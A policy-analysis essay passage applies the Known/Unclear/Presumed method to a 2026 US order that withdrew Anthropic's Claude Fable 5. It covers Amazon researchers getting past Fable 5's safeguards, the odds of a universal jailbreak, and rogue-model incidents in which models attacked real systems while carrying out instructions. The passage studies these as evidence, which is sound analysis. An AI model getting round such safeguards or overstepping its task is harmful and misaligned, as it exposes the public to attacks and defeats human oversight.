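Experienced officials sometimes already do all this in their heads, but experience is least reliable in new situations. Donato cites the decision researcher Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is recognition, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who warned against trusting it where the environment has no stable regularities. Erdmann, who was chief operating officer of the state of Missouri when Covid arrived, saw the agencies with the most deeply embedded experience and routines struggle most. One public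 health authority wanted to know when it could get back to giving physicals for high school sports. Writing the checklist down also lets outsiders read and dispute it.

Staff can also choose an option first and then write the lists to support it. Erdmann said that people often look for history to justify a conviction they already hold, and Bundy's 1965 memorandum on France and Vietnam is an example. Drawing up the lists before discussing options helps only if no one on the staff already favours one, and in most crises someone does. A second aide who favours a different option is probably a better safeguard than any rule about the order of work.

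Some historians doubt that a procedure is the right thing to teach. Francis Gavin, whom Donato quotes, recommends a "historical sensibility" that is "less a method than a practice", and he argues for it at length in his book *Thinking Historically* (2025). Donato replies that methods exist partly to keep such a sensibility sound. Both views have some merit. An aide can learn K/U/P in an afternoon but needs years to develop a feel for history, and without that feel the lists are limited to what the aide already knows or thinks to ask.

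### Does it favour caution?

The New York Review of Books praised the book's guidelines because they "may induce us to hesitate" before acting. A critic could object that officials who learn from the book's cases may come to see delay as wise, because restraint is the right choice in many of them. In one, George Marshall, as Truman's secretary of state, refused to send troops to save the Chinese Nationalists.

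Exposing a presumption can be a reason to move faster as well as a reason to hold back, and Neustadt and May themselves supported Truman's decision to fight in Korea. Zelikow, who led a large investigation of the American response to Covid, points out that the CDC has no authority to run public health programmes anywhere in the country, because that power lies with thousands of state and county bodies. He says nobody running the government in 2020 really understood this, and the country looked to the CDC to create a national testing programme, which the agency had no experience of doing. An aide who had written "the CDC can run national testing" under Presumed, and then checked it, would have had grounds for urging the White House to give the job to someone else at once.

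The complaint has some merit, because the lists cover only what has changed since no action seemed necessary. The belief that things were tolerable before, and would stay tolerable if left alone, can easily go unexamined. An aide can correct for this by listing what the decision-maker would have to presume in order to wait. In March 1976, that list would have included the presumption that clinics could vaccinate people faster than the virus could spread.

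## Sorting the evidence on the release of an AI model

No AI governance course, guide or policy analysis in print appears to use K/U/P by name. The closest example is a workshop that the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how twelve business leaders, technologists, officials and former members of Congress imagined a good future with AI in 2045 and worked backwards to the steps that led there. The participants did this once in the morning and again after hearing three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Lempert and colleagues thought the history broadened the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate its effect. They cite Neustadt and May once, for the general point that the present is often very different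 from the past.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes how the United States and its allies should assess threats from advanced AI. It doesn't use the three lists, although Zelikow recommended them to officials in 2019. It does question two common presumptions, that America is far ahead in AI and that only a few companies can build dangerous systems.

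The example that follows is an illustration, like the tables for 1950 and 1976. There is no public sign that anyone in the American government drew up such lists in June 2026.

### The decision of 12 June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that was unusually good at hacking. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes how the company gave access only to a few major technology firms, under Project Glasswing. Those firms used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

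On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing firms, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, went on general release. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests. If a request concerns hacking, for example, an older, weaker model answers it instead.

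Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export-control rules. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

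Suppose an aide had written lists that Friday afternoon for the Commerce official who had to decide whether Fable 5 could stay on general release. Besides Anthropic's announcement and the Amazon report, the aide could have used two outside assessments of Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model in April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI published on 11 June, reviews the public evidence. On the law, the aide could have used Just Security's 8 June analysis of the president's new executive order on AI, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models.

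| List | Entry | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Only the safeguards differ. | Anthropic, 9 June 2026 |
| Known | Mythos Preview beat earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. | AISI, April 2026 |
| Known | On benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws. | Epoch AI, 11 June 2026 |
| Known | Researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. | Amazon's report, with the government by 12 June 2026 |
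| Unclear | Does that bypass give attackers anything they cannot get from weaker models? | Amazon's report; no outside comparison by that afternoon |
| Unclear | Can someone remove the safeguards altogether? | Anthropic, 9 June 2026: nobody had yet, but AISI had made progress |
| Unclear | How much better is Mythos Preview at finding flaws? | Epoch AI, 11 June 2026 |
| Unclear | Would the courts let the government block a model? | Just Security, 8 June 2026: not without authority from a statute |
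| Presumed | The safeguards will hold. | Needed for keeping Fable 5 on release; Anthropic's position, 9 June 2026 |
| Presumed | Defenders will gain time to fix their software. | Needed for withdrawal; also the reasoning behind the April restriction |
| Presumed | Rivals lag, so attackers cannot soon get the same ability elsewhere. | Needed for withdrawal; Zelikow and colleagues called a similar belief complacent, December 2024 |

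Epoch AI's review appears under both Known and Unclear because hacking requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploiting, and found a clear jump. It had only indirect evidence on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

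Both assessments also concern Mythos Preview, not the model on general release. Epoch AI expected its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement. An aide who listed "Fable 5 is seven months ahead of trend" under Known would be applying the result to a different model and ignoring the safeguards.

### Putting odds on two presumptions

"The safeguards will hold" is too vague to bet on until someone defines "hold". Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user treat a model as if it had no safeguards. It aimed to make such techniques so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. The official could therefore ask advisers for odds on a narrower claim, such as "nobody will use a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a serious attack before 1 September."

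The main evidence was a scheme that paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal one. If each hour of trying had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of success, 1,000 hours would still produce nothing about one time in twenty (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, ten people working full time would expect to succeed within about a week. The calculation is crude, since attackers differ in skill and try the easy ideas first, and Anthropic had other testers too. Still, the 1,000 hours alone could not justify treating a jailbreak as very unlikely. An adviser who thought a serious attack unlikely would have to rely more on Anthropic's monitoring, about which there was less public evidence.

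Alexander's question, what new evidence would change an adviser's mind, applies to both sides. Someone who wanted to keep Fable 5 available might agree to restrict it to the Glasswing firms again if AISI completed a universal jailbreak by the end of June. Someone who wanted to withdraw it might agree to its return as soon as government testers showed that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Testing the weaker models would probably have taken days, and would have settled how serious this bypass was, but not whether a worse one existed.

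The claim that "rivals lag" must also name a rival and a date. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, models on the trend line would catch up around November 2026. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval ran from three to thirteen months, which gives July 2026 to May 2027. Withdrawing Fable 5 in June might therefore have gained about five months, though it could have been almost none or nearly a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already two or three months ahead of trend, but the government can ask an American company to hold a model back, so a bet about Chinese developers is more useful: "no Chinese company will release a model that exploits flaws as well as Mythos Preview before the end of the year." An official who lost that bet would have little reason to go on restricting Fable 5 and could work on getting software fixed instead.

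People on opposite sides of the decision rely on opposite presumptions about rivals. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), a consultancy's analysis from 29 June, warned that limits on American models could hand Chinese competitors a victory. That argument depends on the competitors being close behind, while the case for withdrawing the model to buy time depends on their being well behind. The two sides could have debated this one presumption, for which they at least had benchmark scores.

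Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, because the withdrawal order covered it. According to Anthropic, the first American organisations got it back on 26 June. Defenders still had Mythos Preview, which was only modestly weaker, so the loss was probably small, but any estimate of how much time they gained should account for it.

### What later evidence changed

The question about Amazon's bypass was the first to change category. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, argued that other public models could find the same flaws. By 30 June Anthropic had tested this more widely. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. The entry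 could then move to Known, with a note that the developer had run the tests. Kimi K2.7's success is weak evidence of how far Chinese models lag, because the task was easy enough for all the models tested.

The presumption about safeguards changed less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had still not heard of any universal jailbreak. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. This government opinion is useful, but it reached the public through Anthropic, which it favours.

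The end of the controls is not evidence that the bypass was harmless. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after the company agreed to security commitments. Officials may have decided that the danger was small, or they may have got the concessions they wanted.

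The legal question stayed under Unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the export rules fit the case poorly. The government finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

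Over the summer, evidence emerged on a point missing from the table. In August, the Center for American Progress wrote of numerous recently disclosed hacking incidents involving rogue models. Such an incident can happen without a malicious user. If testers tell a model that it is in a simulation and ask it to break into a system, but a set-up mistake has connected it to the internet, the model could attack a real company while doing what the testers asked.

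Every entry about danger in the June table concerns people who might misuse the model, and none concerns what the model might do while carrying out an ordinary instruction. The launch announcement had reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, based on an automated assessment, and an aide could easily have accepted that without question. "The model will stay within its task" was a presumption, and a careful aide might have noticed it by asking what the assessment had tested. How often models overstep in normal use now goes under Unclear, because a count of incidents does not show it.

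No later evidence could settle the dispute between Anthropic and the government over standards. Both accepted that a bypass existed. Anthropic thought a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product, and that a standard requiring recall would stop nearly all new releases. An official who believes that no bypass is acceptable in a model this capable holds what Neustadt and May called a truth, and test results will not change it. The government may also have had other motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that the administration was not very worried about the model and was pursuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress strongly criticised the order but allowed that it may have been legitimate.

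### Forecasters who agree on the facts

The value of five months depends on how AI develops next. Two publications from 2025 take different views on this, and the Known, Unclear and Presumed lists make them easier to compare. Both accept that AI's abilities have grown quickly.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how AI could overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027. By the end of that year, AI is better than human experts at nearly everything, because it has sped up AI research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades. They argue that how fast people and organisations change will matter more than AI's capability. They also stress the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its usefulness in real work.

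The AI Futures Project presents its dates as uncertain, so they go under Unclear. The deeper disagreement is over two if/then claims: "if AI speeds up AI research, it will soon surpass experts at nearly everything" and "if AI becomes much more capable, institutions will still limit how fast it changes the world." Each group has reasons for its claim, but an official who adopts either claim without checking those reasons is presuming it.

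The choice affects the June decision. If AI research is about to accelerate sharply, a few months' delay could be very valuable, or rivals could speed up too and erase the benefit. If institutions determine the pace, the delay helps only if hospitals and water companies use it to install the fixes, so an official should look at how long that takes them. Alexander's question might get useful answers from both groups. The AI Futures Project could say what slowdown in research would lengthen its forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say what success in real workplaces would shorten theirs.

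Both groups can draw on the same measurements. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour. It found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024.

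The one-hour figure goes under Known, along with its date and the kind of task. A forecast for two years later does not belong there, because any single figure presumes that a particular doubling rate will continue. If the figure doubles every seven months, it will reach nearly 11 hours in two years. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours, which is more than a working week and a half.

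Treating the horizon as a measure of work in general requires a further inference, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and completing half of them does not show that a model is reliable.

### Expiry dates and interested sources

If capabilities double every few months, a Known entry about them can mislead by the next quarter. It can also mislead from the start if it omits the model's version. Some sceptics said that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they were partly right, because some testers had used an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that went to the Glasswing firms in April had the same name but was much stronger. An aide should record the exact version, the test and its date, along with a date for rechecking the entry. Three months is probably long enough to wait before rechecking a claim about what the best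 models can do.

Evidence from the company whose product is under review is harder to deal with. Zelikow and colleagues wrote that "companies should not grade their own homework", but recognised that a few companies have most of the money and expertise for testing models. They wanted governments at least to be able to judge the quality of the companies' work. Outside reviews can also rely partly on a company's own evidence. Epoch AI is independent of Anthropic, but some of the scores in its index come from Anthropic's publications.

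Anthropic also has competing interests, because it gains if customers believe its model is exceptionally capable and if officials believe its safeguards are exceptionally strong. An aide can allow for this by recording who ran a test as well as who published it, and by giving more weight to admissions that hurt the publisher. For example, Anthropic disclosed AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak on the day it launched Fable 5, when it had strong commercial reasons to leave the finding out.

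Even with better sourcing, officials lack evidence when they have to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from the international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may impose measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

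An aide using K/U/P can estimate how long it would take to answer each question on the Unclear list, though the method does not resolve the dilemma. Comparing Amazon's results with those of weaker models took at most eighteen days. Finding out whether defenders use extra time well could take a year. The official also needs to know which choices can be undone. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers that it can cut off, so the government could withdraw the model in an evening and restore it in July, with some harm to customers. If a company instead publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, nobody can withdraw them. Zelikow and colleagues therefore wanted an independent evaluation before any such release. An official with the same three lists could reasonably let a company sell access to a model but object to its publishing the weights.
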